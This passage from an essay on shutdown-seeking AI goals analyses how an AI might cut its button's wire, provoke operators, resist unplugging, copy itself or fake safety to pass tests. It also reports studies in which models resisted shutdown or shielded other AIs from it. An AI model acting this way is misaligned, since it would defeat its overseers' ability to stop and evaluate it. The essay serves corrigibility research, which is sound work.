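| The AI cuts the button's wire, then presses it | achieved | not achieved | not achieved |
| The AI provokes its operators into cutting the power | not achieved | achieved | not achieved |
| The AI destroys the building it runs in | not achieved | achieved | not achieved |
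| The operators unplug the AI before it reaches the button | not achieved | achieved | not achieved |
| The AI starts a successor, then presses a working button | achieved | achieved | achieved |

Pressing a working button achieves all three goals. Pressing the button after cutting its wire achieves only the press goal, because the AI keeps running. Provoking the operators or destroying the building achieves only the shutdown goal, because nobody presses the button.

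Under the combined goal, the AI gains nothing by cutting the wire, provoking the operators or destroying the building. These actions would also spoil its chance of success, because it needs a connected button and has to be running to press it. If the button breaks, the AI has a reason to get it repaired, as it would under the shutdown goal. But it has no reason to use a bomb if the repair is slow, because being shut down by an explosion wouldn't satisfy the goal.

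An AI that starts a successor before pressing the button still achieves all three goals, because the press stops the AI itself. The combined goal adds no protection against this, so the button has to stop successors too.

A press can also cause a shutdown in ways that nobody intended. An AI could connect the button to a bomb and press it, or the button might set off an alarm that frightens the staff into cutting the power. The press causes the shutdown in both cases, so the goal should also require that it do so through the shutdown mechanism the designers installed, without alterations.

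### Why the AI may resist unplugging

An AI with the shutdown goal achieves it when the operators unplug the system, but an AI with the combined goal fails because the button wasn't pressed. Like an AI with the press goal, it therefore has a reason to resist unplugging and any other way of stopping it that doesn't involve pressing the button.

This is an inference from the definition of the goal. Conitzer mentions the combined goal in one sentence and doesn't discuss the problem. Goldstein and Robinson describe a similar problem when they warn that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist people who try to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. Operators who pull the plug similarly take away an AI's chance to press the button.

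How strongly the AI resists being unplugged depends on what it expects from staying on. Suppose achieving the combined goal is worth 100 to it, it has a 2 percent chance of ever reaching the button, and it has 50 hours of useful work left, each worth 1. Staying on is then worth about 52, and being unplugged is worth 0. Most of the AI's reason to resist comes from the work, as with the coffee robot. If its goal were only to be shut down, being unplugged would be worth 100, which would outweigh the work.

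An AI that works only for a promise of access to the button has more to lose. If it believes there is a 0.95 probability that the promise will be kept, it loses 95 when it is unplugged halfway through the task. The combined goal is therefore poorly suited to designs that rely on a promise.

An AI that can quickly reach a working button has little need to resist being unplugged, since it can press the button first. The dangerous case is an AI that can deceive its operators or copy itself but can't reach the button, perhaps because the designers overlooked one of its abilities. The button has then failed as a safeguard and the operators need another way to stop the AI, but the combined goal gives it a reason to resist, because being unplugged would prevent the press. The operators could reassure it by promising to switch it back on, so that unplugging it only delays the press, but they may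 want it off permanently.

The combined goal makes the AI care about how it stops as well as whether it stops, so the theorem in *The shutdown problem*, which assumes that an agent cares only about results, doesn't cover it. This is not very reassuring, because caring about how it stops gives the AI a reason to guard against being unplugged.

Thorstad's example of a dog on a walk suggests a possible answer. The dog wants to eat something it has picked up, but once its owner says to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. An AI could likewise prefer to press its own button, yet accept being unplugged once people have asked it to stop. This works only if the AI cares more about such requests than about pressing the button. Thorstad adds that a request to stop is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, but that won't persuade an AI whose main goal gives catastrophes no weight.

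### Accepting any harmless halt as second best

An obvious repair is a ranked goal, under which the AI would prefer to stop by pressing the button but would accept any other harmless halt as almost as good. Suppose its own press is worth 100, another harmless halt is worth 99, and anything else is worth 0. The operators come to unplug it, and it is 90 percent sure that it could slip away and reach the button. If it expects to be harmlessly unplugged later should the attempt fail, slipping away is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 99 = 99.9, which is 0.9 more than the 99 it gets by accepting the unplugging. A 1 percent risk that slipping away leads to no harmless halt would wipe out this gain.

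Without such a risk, even a tiny gain can decide what an AI does. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that gets as much utility from shutting down as from carrying on, but still avoids its shutdown button because going round it earns a trivial reward. With the ranked goal, designers could prevent this by penalising evasion by more than the difference between the two halts, which is 1 in the example. But if the button took absolute priority over other halts, no finite penalty would be enough.

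Provocation is a harder problem, because a halt by the operators is now worth 99 to the AI. In the earlier example based on the model by Soares and colleagues, where the AI's work is worth 10 to it, the AI accepts unplugging only if a halt is worth more than 10, and it provokes its operators if a halt is worth more than 10.75. The safe range is therefore between 10 and 10.75, far below 99.

The designers could instead count a provoked shutdown as harmful, and therefore worthless. The AI would then accept being unplugged when the operators had freely chosen it, and would have no reason to provoke them. But it would need a good understanding of what counts as provocation, and of harm in general.

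Designers could also rank harmlessness strictly above shutdown. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe ranked requirements, where an agent considers lower requirements only after satisfying the higher ones. This would stop the AI from accepting damage in return for a slightly more reliable shutdown. But almost any action carries some risk of harm, so an AI that minimised this risk before considering anything else might never press the button. Benavoli and colleagues accept that such rankings are much harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain, and say that the surrounding infrastructure must be able to handle the move to a safe state.

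Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks goals with ordinary numbers, weighting safety goals heavily enough that useful work can't outweigh them. One of these goals is to leave the off-switch working, and the AI loses utility if it changes the expected chance that the switch would stop it. Designers could add this goal to the combined goal and extend it to the plug and every other off-switch. The AI might still talk people out of using them, although Nayebi's separate truthfulness goal would discourage it from lying to them. The full scheme doesn't suit a safety valve, because it also penalises an AI for shutting itself down.

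### What "quickly and gracefully" requires

Even an AI that presses the right button may do a great deal first. Conitzer therefore wants a sufficiently powerful AI to shut down gracefully and quickly, without much effect on the world.

Stopping a system quickly can conflict with stopping it gracefully. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares how law has dealt with stopping dangerous machines. Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, generally safely. In a process plant, an abrupt stop can cause the hazardous release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in stages. An AI halfway through moving a bank's records to a new database is more like the plant. It may leave the records in a mess if it stops at once, but letting it take an hour to finish also gives it an hour in which to do other things.

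An agent that stops on command may not shut down cleanly. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, but it also deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges.

Designers could reduce the conflict by giving the AI only work that it can drop at any moment, with a simpler program ready to finish or undo a half-done job. A strict time limit on shutdown would then do little damage.

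### Measuring side effects

Conitzer hopes research on limiting side effects can help ensure that the AI presses the button and does nothing else. Like the penalty for the cauldron robot, methods in this field typically penalise departures from a baseline, often inaction, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026).

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) measure an AI's impact against a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning it on. The AI maximizes *U* = *u* − *μR*, where *u* is the value of its task, *R* measures its impact, and *μ* sets how much the impact matters. One way to measure impact is to pick millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and have the AI estimate how much its being on changes their probabilities. A quiet press of the button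 should barely change these probabilities, while a catastrophic way of stopping would change many of them.

This baseline could lead the AI to undo its earlier work before it shuts down. After a year of useful service, the world may differ in many ways from one without the AI, and undoing that work could reduce the AI's penalty. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) reports this kind of behaviour in a small simulated world, where the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break.

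Their own method, attainable utility preservation, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it doesn't keep penalising the agent for past work. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent can expect to get from auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The method divides the penalty by the total the agent could get after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight *λ*, and subtracts it from the agent's reward. With randomly chosen auxiliary goals, the full version got the best outcome in all five small worlds Turner and colleagues tried. In one of them, the agent could reach its main goal only by disabling an off-switch, and it left the switch alone.

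For a shutdown-seeking AI, however, the press itself counts as a very large side effect under this measure. An agent that is off can't achieve any auxiliary goal, so stopping incurs the full penalty. In the simulated worlds, reaching the main goal was worth 1 and ended the episode, so the agent received 1 − *λ* for it. With *λ* at 0.67, the agent still went to the goal for the remaining 0.33. With *λ* above 1, it never did, and an AI that valued shutdown at 1 would likewise never press its button.

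An explosion would receive the same penalty as simply pressing the button, because both leave the AI unable to do anything and the measure covers only the AI's own abilities. The designers would have to exempt the shutdown from the penalty and measure what people, or another agent that was still running, could do afterwards.

Most research on the side effects of language-model agents has tested how they behave, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adapts attainable utility preservation to control such agents while they work. Several overseers, which may be smaller models, score each action the agent proposes. An action's penalty depends on how far these scores differ from the overseers' scores for a cautious baseline action. In tests on programming tasks, weak overseers constrained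 a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent.

This version might suit a safety valve better, because the designers choose the baseline. Once the AI has reached the button, they could make pressing it the baseline action, so that pressing carried no penalty and any action the overseers scored differently from pressing did. But Overman and Bayati set the penalty's weight by trial and error, raising it after bad outcomes and lowering it after good ones. This keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target. A safety valve may have to work the first time, though, and even a low average rate allows one catastrophe.

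### Making the button the easiest way to stop

The wording of the goal matters less if the button is by far the easiest way for the AI to stop. Suppose shutting down is worth 1 to an AI with the plain shutdown goal, and each hour of effort subtracts 0.001. The AI can reach the button in a minute, and the button works 99.9 percent of the time. Destroying the building would take 100 hours to prepare and would work 99.99 percent of the time. Pressing the button is worth about 0.999, and destroying the building is worth 0.9999 − 0.1 = 0.8999. The AI therefore presses the button, even though its goal doesn't include avoiding harm.

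Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, uses resource requirements in a similar way for an AI that should neither press nor disable its stop button. The designers build the AI and the button so that doing either would take substantial physical resources. In one arrangement, the AI stops when it no longer receives messages from a control centre. To forge them, it would have to crack the encryption or steal the key, both of which should take substantial resources. For a safety valve, tampering should take just as many resources, but pressing should take almost none.

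The difficulty of other ways to stop offers less protection against a very capable AI. If the AI in the example could arrange the explosion in a minute, the explosion would be worth almost 0.9999, and the AI would choose it over the button. The designers therefore need to let the AI reach the button while other ways of stopping are still difficult for it, which is a reason to keep the inner sandbox weak. If the AI can't reach the button at all, the easiest remaining way to stop may be to provoke its operators into shutting it down. Whether it has any reason to do so then depends on how its goal is worded.

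## Training or instructing an AI to have the chosen goal

Designers can give a modern AI their chosen goal only indirectly, by training it with rewards or describing the goal to it in words. Either way, the AI may end up pursuing something else.

### How the sign of the rewards matters

Martin and colleagues worked out what it means for an agent that learns from rewards to be switched off. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. The agent assigns a probability to each possible percept, and in their model these probabilities may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, for example, the agent estimates a 3 percent chance that no percept will arrive. Without a new percept it can't choose another action, so its run ends.

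They proved that, for an agent that maximizes its total reward, dying in this sense has exactly the same value as permanently entering a state where every reward is 0. Nobody has to program this zero reward, and the agent doesn't need an explicit concept of death.

Two further theorems concern an agent that knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative and it always has some option worth more than 0, it avoids any action that would certainly and immediately kill it. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.9. Running forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 and halting is worth 0, so it keeps running. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, running forever is worth −5 and halting is still worth 0, so the agent halts as soon as it can.

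Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually doesn't change what an agent does. It matters here because the reward for death stays at zero while the other rewards change.

The subtraction gives the agent a shutdown goal and keeps useful work as a secondary objective. Suppose each step of work earned 0.5 before the change and each idle step earned 0. They now earn −0.5 and −1, so an agent that can't shut down still prefers to work. The discount factor determines how likely success must be for the agent to attempt a shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.9, a future of continued work is worth −5, or −4.5 after a step's discount. An attempt takes one step and loses 0.5 in reward from work, while success avoids the −4.5. The agent therefore makes the attempt if the chance of success is above 0.5/4.5, or about 11 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 1 percent.

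These theorems describe idealised agents that no computer could run, and Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently. A trained neural network does not necessarily try to maximise its reward. Rewards shape the network during training, but its goals afterwards depend on what it has learned.

### What an agent concludes from surviving

An agent that learns about its environment never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues proved that whenever such an agent survives a real risk of dying, it shifts its belief away from the risky environment and towards an otherwise identical safe one. In the long run, AIXI, the idealised learner they study, comes to expect almost no chance of dying at the next step, whatever the true chance is.

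Suppose an agent thinks a button is equally likely to be one that shuts it down 90 percent of the time or one that does nothing. It presses the button and stays on. The probability of staying on was 0.1 if the button can shut it down and 1 if it can't, so the agent's belief that the button can shut it down falls from 50 percent to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. Its estimate of the chance that the next press will shut it down falls from 45 percent to about 8 percent. If it stays on after another press, that estimate falls below 1 percent.

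A shutdown-seeking agent might therefore give up on a fairly good button after one misfire. Its beliefs about untried methods would not change in the same way. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that never jumps off a cliff and so never stops believing that the jump might kill it. If the shutdown-seeking agent thinks some untried, destructive method has a 30 percent chance of working, that method would then look much better than pressing the button again.

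Ordinary training avoids this bias because the learning algorithm is separate from the agent, so it keeps running after each shutdown and can record which presses worked. The bias could return in an AI that keeps learning from its own experience after release.

### Three ways to reward shutdown

Designers could reward every press, pay once for a completed shutdown, or charge the agent for each step it stays on. The table assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and useful work that earns 0.5 per step:

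| Reward design | Value of halting at once | Value of the best way to stay on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every press | 1 | 10, by disabling the halt and pressing at every step | The agent learns to want presses |
| 6, paid once, for a completed shutdown | 6 | 5, by working | The agent stays on if the payment is too small |
| A charge of 1 for every step | 0 | −5, by working | Any ending will do, including a destructive one |

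Rewarding button presses may teach the AI to care about the button itself. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a possible remedy, the negative rewards studied by Martin and colleagues, which would build the goal of shutdown more deeply into the learning process. This removes the button from the reward, but an agent that receives a negative reward at every step gains as much from crashing its server as from pressing the button. The remedy therefore avoids the weakness of the press goal but introduces that of the shutdown goal.

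A single reward is more flexible, because the trainers can make it depend on how the agent stopped. They could give it only when the press caused the shutdown, which would target the combined goal directly. They would have to check that everything had stopped and then credit the reward to the agent's last action. The reward must also exceed the value of carrying on, which is 5 in the example but would be 50 with a discount factor of 0.99.

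Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft describes another goal, which the AI achieves either by never developing a dangerous ability or by shutting down. An AI with the plain shutdown goal has a reason to learn hacking if hacking opens the safe that holds the button. The either-or goal removes that reason, because the AI already achieves it by not learning to hack. They acknowledge that designing a reward for this goal is a challenge. To give the reward correctly, the trainers would have to know whether the AI had the ability, but a safety valve is meant for abilities they have failed to notice.

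Whether a penalty for each step gives the agent a reason to press the button depends on how the training software records the stop. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, distinguish two ways of recording an emergency stop. If the software records a termination, everything after the stop counts as 0. If it records a truncation, the episode still ends, but the software adds an estimate of the reward the agent would have received by continuing. For the agent in the table, the future after a press is worth 0 if the press is recorded as a termination and −5 if it is recorded as a truncation. The future without a press is also worth −5, so under truncation the agent gains nothing by pressing.

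In one experiment by Pronovost and colleagues, recording stops as terminations was enough to teach agents to avoid them, even though the stops carried no penalty. The agents also became much worse at their task. The researchers explain that an agent can't collect any more reward once the episode has ended. They wanted a stop to correct the agent without signalling the end of all future reward, so they recorded stops as truncations instead. Designers who want an agent to seek shutdown need to record stops as terminations.

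### Agents that end episodes early

Machine-learning researchers have encountered this effect as a bug. According to *DERAIL* (2020), a set of simple tasks for finding faults in programs that learn from demonstrations, many such programs wrongly assign a value of 0 to the end of an episode. In two of the tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two positions until time runs out, or go to a third position and end the episode early. Each step earns a reward of 1 in one task and −1 in the other. A program biased towards stopping early does badly in the first task but well in the second, so a researcher who ran only the second would think the program worked.

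*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports results for a widely used method that rewards an agent for behaving like a demonstrator. With positive rewards, the agent did not learn the task in any environment and always kept going until the time limit. Negative rewards worked better where completing the task was the only way to end the episode. In an environment with several possible endings, where the agent had to go to a particular door, negative rewards led to shorter episodes but fewer successes.

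That is good evidence that penalizing learning agents for every step they keep running makes them look for ways to stop, but they don't reliably choose the way their designers intended. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) adds that when rewards are always negative, an agent tends to return to endings it has already found, even failures, because the terminal state has a value of zero. An agent that once stopped by crashing might keep crashing without ever trying the button.

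An agent may also end its episodes early when that isn't its best option. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching program in which an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 10. Each step costs 0.1, and falling into a pit ends the episode. If a student changes the reward for a pit from −10 to 5, the agent starts entering pits. With the program's usual discount factor of 0.95, the nearest pit is then worth about 4.0 from the start and the goal about 6.4, so the agent should continue to the goal, but it has explored too little to learn this. If the student raises the pit's reward to 20, a pit is the best choice, and the agent's behaviour looks the same.

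An AI that presses its button throughout training may want to be shut down, or it may want the button to be pressed and never have discovered that it could cut the button's wire first.

### Why training may not separate the goals

In ordinary training the button works, so every rewarded episode satisfies all three goals, and more episodes of the same kind would not separate them. If anything, the agent is more likely to learn the press as its goal, because it can observe the button going down but never observes itself being off.

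Trainers restart the system for each new episode, so no shutdown in training is permanent. Training could therefore give the same rewards to an AI that wants to be off forever, one that wants to be off briefly and one that wants to return to the start of the episode. An AI that remembers earlier episodes may even learn that pressing the button gets it another run.

In goal misgeneralization, an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The best-known demonstration is a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. It still jumped over obstacles well, but it had learned to pursue the end of the level instead of the coin. A shutdown-seeking AI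 whose button was always in the same corner might similarly learn to go to the corner.

The experiments by Pronovost and colleagues show how a training signal can leave the goal undetermined. They trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, with an emergency stop if it came down too fast near the ground. An agent can avoid the stop by landing gently or by never going near the ground, and agents trained only to avoid stops stayed in the air. They did what the signal rewarded in the same setting where they had learned it, so this isn't quite goal misgeneralization, but the cause is similar because more than one behaviour satisfied the signal. Agents landed successfully when the training also kept them close to an earlier, imperfect landing policy.

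Trainers of a shutdown-seeking AI could also include episodes in which a press or a shutdown happens without the other. Giving no reward for pressing a disconnected button would count against the press goal. To train the AI toward the combined goal, they could also give no reward for a shutdown without a press. But each case rules out only the mistakes it covers. An AI trained with cut wires may still have learned nothing about blocked signals or copies on other computers.

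The AI might not learn a general goal. In the comments on Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft, Gwern Branwen argued that a general-purpose AI trained with a button in one simple world would learn to press it only there. In any other task, it would notice almost immediately that it was in a different environment and have no reason to look for a button. Putting buttons in many training environments should help, but the world outside training will still look different from all of them.

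### When approaching the button earns reward

An AI can also learn the wrong reward from people who know exactly what they want. Marklund and colleagues trace the confusion of means and ends to a common way of learning rewards from human judgments, in which people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one. The software counts the preferred clip as containing more reward, but people also judge by what they expect to happen next.

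A rater may prefer a clip in which the AI walks up to its shutdown button because the AI will probably press the button next. The training software then assigns reward to the walk itself. Marklund and colleagues proved that, if raters judge this way and compare enough single steps, the learned reward for each situation equals its long-run value, apart from a constant, so the AI is rewarded just for standing next to the button.

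If shutdown is worth 10 once and standing next to the button is worth 1 per step, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 gets 20 by standing there forever, so it stays on. Unlike the coffee robot, which avoids shutdown because it has work to do, this AI stays on because it values being near the button for its own sake.

Permanent shutdown is an extreme case of the problem, because an AI can achieve it only once but can wait beside the button for as long as its hardware lasts. Marklund and colleagues caution that their proof of severe misalignment covers only one small model, and that real learned rewards probably won't fit their definition exactly. But the agent in Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder, which suggests that the effect isn't confined to that model.

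Andrew Ng and colleagues published a method in 1999 that rewards progress without changing which behaviour is best. It gives each situation a score and rewards the AI for changes in the score. Suppose the place next to the button scores 1, while everywhere else, including being off, scores 0. With a discount factor of 0.95, the AI gains 0.95 when it arrives, loses 0.05 for each step it waits and loses 1 when it leaves or is switched off, so it can't gain by waiting. This works if the designers write the reward for progress themselves. It helps less when the reward comes from human ratings, because nobody then knows which part is for progress and which is for the shutdown.

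### Giving the goal in words

Goldstein replied to Branwen that some AI agents get their goals in plain English. The instructions for an agent built around a language model can state that its goal is to be shut down, a goal he considered relatively well defined.

Goldstein and Robinson also expect language models' common sense to help. They imagine an assistant asked to get milk from the corner store, which has run out. An overly literal assistant might buy milk elsewhere, sell it to the corner store and buy it back. An assistant with common sense would understand that its owner just wants milk. Hopefully, the same AI would also understand that "shut down" doesn't mean destroying the building. But understanding what people meant is different from caring about it, and a language model's training affects both.

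One suggestion is to order an AI with the shutdown goal to stay on. It could then shut down only by learning to disobey, which is the ability the designers want to detect. Branwen doubted that this would produce a general tendency to disobey, because the AI would learn the two contradictory commands as one more of the countless special cases in human language.

Conitzer worries about a less deliberate conflict. Suppose an AI has been trained, or instructed at a higher level, to always complete every objective. Its operator then tells it to shut down quickly or, if it can't, to do some task. The AI may put off the shutdown until it has done the task as well as possible, perhaps making major changes in the world along the way. It would eventually complete both objectives, but the shutdown would come too late to protect anyone.

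Experiments suggest that current models do face such conflicts. In the study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad reviews, an instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance from around 90 percent of runs to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when the instruction made clear that the shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2 percent when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

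Models' resistance to shutdown may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal. Its resistance disappeared when the instructions said that allowing shutdown came first, and the same change eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. Thorstad adds that resistance also disappeared when researchers told models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive.

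Thorstad is right to be cautious about the resistance itself, because the study used a single task with nothing important at stake, and one model accounted for most of the resistance. But in 2026, Zhang and colleagues still found models that acted to block decisions about themselves. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes another 2026 study, by researchers at two University of California campuses, in which leading models defied direct instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. A designer can't assume that instructions are the only influence on what a model does about shutdown.

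The wording that worked best on Grok 4, which gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, would be risky for a shutdown-seeking AI. It is fairly harmless for a model that only has to let people switch it off, but an AI looking for ways to stop would read it as permission to ignore an instruction not to hurt anyone. A better instruction would rank shutdown above the task but below a ban on serious harm. These experiments provide little evidence about whether a model would get that additional ranking right. They tested whether models allow shutdown without asking them to seek it, so they also can't show how often a shutdown-seeking model would stop too early.

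### Tests that tell the goals apart

To find out which goal an AI has learned, testers need a situation in which the goals lead to different actions. The simplest uses a button that the AI knows will not halt it, with another harmless off-switch within reach. For an AI that also has useful work left to do, the results should look like this:

| Test | Press goal | Shutdown goal | Combined goal |
|---|---|---|---|
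| The button doesn't halt the AI, but the other off-switch does | presses the button | uses the other switch | asks for a repair |
| Both work, and the other switch is slightly easier to use | presses the button | uses the other switch | presses the button |
| Only the button works, and the AI could easily disconnect it first | disconnects it, then presses it | presses it | presses it |

No single row distinguishes all the alternatives from every other possible goal. An AI might press a dead button out of habit, or because it has learned to go where the button usually is. Testers can check for this by moving the button, changing its colour or putting a second one beside it. The AI must also know whether the button works, because if it wrongly believes that a dead button will halt it, it will press the button whichever of the three goals it has.

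Suppose testers think the press goal and the shutdown goal are equally likely. Suppose also that in the test with the dead button, an AI with the shutdown goal uses the other switch 95 percent of the time, and an AI with the press goal uses it 5 percent of the time. If the AI uses the other switch, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it has the shutdown goal.

The result is much weaker evidence if the AI can recognise the test. Suppose an AI with the press goal recognises it 60 percent of the time and then uses the other switch 95 percent of the time, as the testers hope. Its overall rate of using that switch rises from 5 to 59 percent, and the testers' confidence that the AI has the chosen goal falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.59), or about 62 percent. Repeating the test may not help, because an AI that has recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

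Goldstein and Robinson accept that their proposal doesn't solve this problem. A dangerous AI might work out that people are testing it and imitate a safe one so that they release it. Conitzer likewise fears that imperfect training could produce an AI that appears to pursue the right objective but does so only within the range of situations people evaluate.

To imitate a shutdown-seeking AI, an AI that secretly wants to keep running has to press a working button and risk never being restarted. How much it expects to lose by pressing depends on how likely it thinks a restart is. Suppose release is worth 100 to it, and pressing the button raises its chance of release from 10 to 90 percent, provided that somebody switches it back on. If it is sure of a restart, pressing is worth 90 and refusing is worth 10, so it presses and passes the test. If it thinks a restart is only 5 percent likely, pressing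 is worth 4.5, so it refuses and reveals that it isn't shutdown-seeking.

A shutdown the AI believes is permanent is therefore a much stronger test. This is hard to arrange because an AI that knows how developers work will expect them to restart it, as they did after every training episode. An AI that regards its copies as itself may also not mind losing one.

Even an honest test result applies only to the AI as it was when tested. Goldstein and Robinson point out that people's basic desires change, sometimes on a whim, and that an AI able to change its goals could lose the goal of shutting down. Conitzer raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable AI might start to value survival for its own sake. Testers would need to repeat their tests after further training and as the AI becomes more capable, but a more capable AI is also more likely to recognise the tests.

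## Deciding whether to give an AI a goal about its own shutdown

Even if an AI has learned exactly the intended goal, whether it protects people also depends on what its designers and everyone else who builds AI do. Conitzer sets out what they must do in an informal theorem, which concludes that people would then never create a dangerous AI.

### Four conditions for the safety valve to work

Conitzer describes each AI by a capabilities vector, which is a list of scores for its abilities. A vector is dangerous if an AI with those scores could, for example, break out of the outer sandbox, manipulate people or launch more AIs. For every dangerous vector, the theorem assumes that:

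- Some vector with a lower score for every ability is already enough to get out of the inner sandbox, and so is every vector above it.
- Before building the dangerous AI, people try one whose scores lie between these two vectors, and finish evaluating it.
- That AI immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button.
- People then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at scores of 8 for hacking and 6 for persuasion, and can leave the inner sandbox at scores of 5 and 3. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that somebody has built the dangerous AI. People would already have tested a weaker one with scores of, say, 6 and 4. That AI could have left the sandbox, so it would have pressed the button, and people would have stopped before they reached 8 and 6.

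The proof is short because its four assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion. Conitzer calls them rather strong and says the exercise is meant to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof. If each assumption independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, there would be only a 66 percent chance that all four were true.

The inner sandbox condition requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability and to provide an exit that requires less of each ability than the dangerous AI has. An AI that is an expert hacker but scores only 2 in persuasion can't use an exit that requires a 3 in persuasion, so a single general puzzle won't catch an AI with very uneven abilities.

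If abilities rise in large jumps, developers might go straight from scores of 4 and 2 to scores of 8 and 6. The first AI able to reach the button would then already be dangerous. It may still press the button, but the theorem no longer guarantees that people avoid creating such an AI. Developers could cause a jump by training a much larger model, or by giving new tools to a model they have already tested.

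An AI that can reach the button but doesn't press it can give its testers false confidence that it can't get out. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that it can, and that an AI able to get out would press the button 90 percent of the time. If the AI doesn't press it, their estimate falls to about 2 percent. But if such an AI would really press only half the time, the estimate should fall only to 11 percent. The testers would then be too willing to build a stronger AI.

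The last condition applies to everyone. If one company stops after its AI presses the button, a competitor may still build the dangerous AI.

### Operators who make the next shutdown harder

Conitzer thinks it might make sense to restart the AI if people first study what happened and learn enough to be comfortable continuing. If they immediately strengthen the inner sandbox instead, the first shutdown will have achieved nothing. Developers might also compete over who will take the larger risk.

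These risks add up. If each strengthening has a 10 percent chance of leaving a dangerous AI unable to reach the button, the chance of this happening at least once in five rounds is 41 percent. Even if people fix the weakness each time, Conitzer expects that an ability nobody anticipated will probably cause trouble eventually.

Any safety plan that relies on stopping AI after a warning has this problem. But the temptation is stronger with a shutdown-seeking AI, because each warning also takes away a working system that its owners want back.

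### Adding the goal to other safeguards

The goal could still help when some of these conditions fail. Suppose the designers overlook an AI's growing ability to design dangerous viruses, but the AI happens to become good enough at hacking to open the sandbox first. It shuts down, and people may take a safer path without learning about the other danger. Conitzer therefore suggests using the goal in addition to whatever makes the AI's ordinary work safe.

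Conitzer also asks whether anyone could prove that adding the goal never makes things less safe. This can't be proved in general, because an AI that is accidentally too powerful might turn out to be good for people, and the goal would have stopped it. Proving it would require assuming that people want to shut down any AI whose abilities make them uncomfortable.

That assumption isn't enough, because the goal can create new dangers, such as an AI that provokes its operators. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster without the goal, and the goal would prevent half of those disasters. If the goal also adds a 2 percent chance of a new kind of disaster, the total risk falls from 10 to about 7 percent. If it adds more than about 5 percent, the AI is safer without the goal.

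### Wasted effort and sudden dependence

Gunter and colleagues think an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it stops instead of working. Conitzer accepts that one of today's language models might waste time trying to stop. But Conitzer expects future systems to give up when they should, because companies want AI that makes nearly optimal decisions, especially when it handles customers' purchases.

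That seems reasonable for an AI that remembers its failed attempts, but an agent that starts every session with no memory may repeat them. Ten minutes of escape attempts take 2 percent of an eight-hour session but 17 percent of a one-hour session. The designers could reduce the waste by telling each new session what earlier ones had tried.

Even a small loss might discourage companies from using the goal, and a few firms that refuse to accept the loss could create serious risks for everyone. Goldstein and Robinson call the benefits that people give up to make an AI safer a "safety tax". They suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to check that the process is safe, and then building AIs with other goals for customers. This avoids the tax, but they acknowledge that the AIs customers use would lack the tripwire.

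They also consider whether the goal might encourage an AI to develop the dangerous abilities it needs to reach the button. They doubt it would do so more than other goals, because such abilities are useful for almost any goal. They add that a shutdown-seeking AI would use them only to shut down. This is true if the button is the easiest way to stop, but an AI that has learned to hack could also use that skill to frighten its operators.

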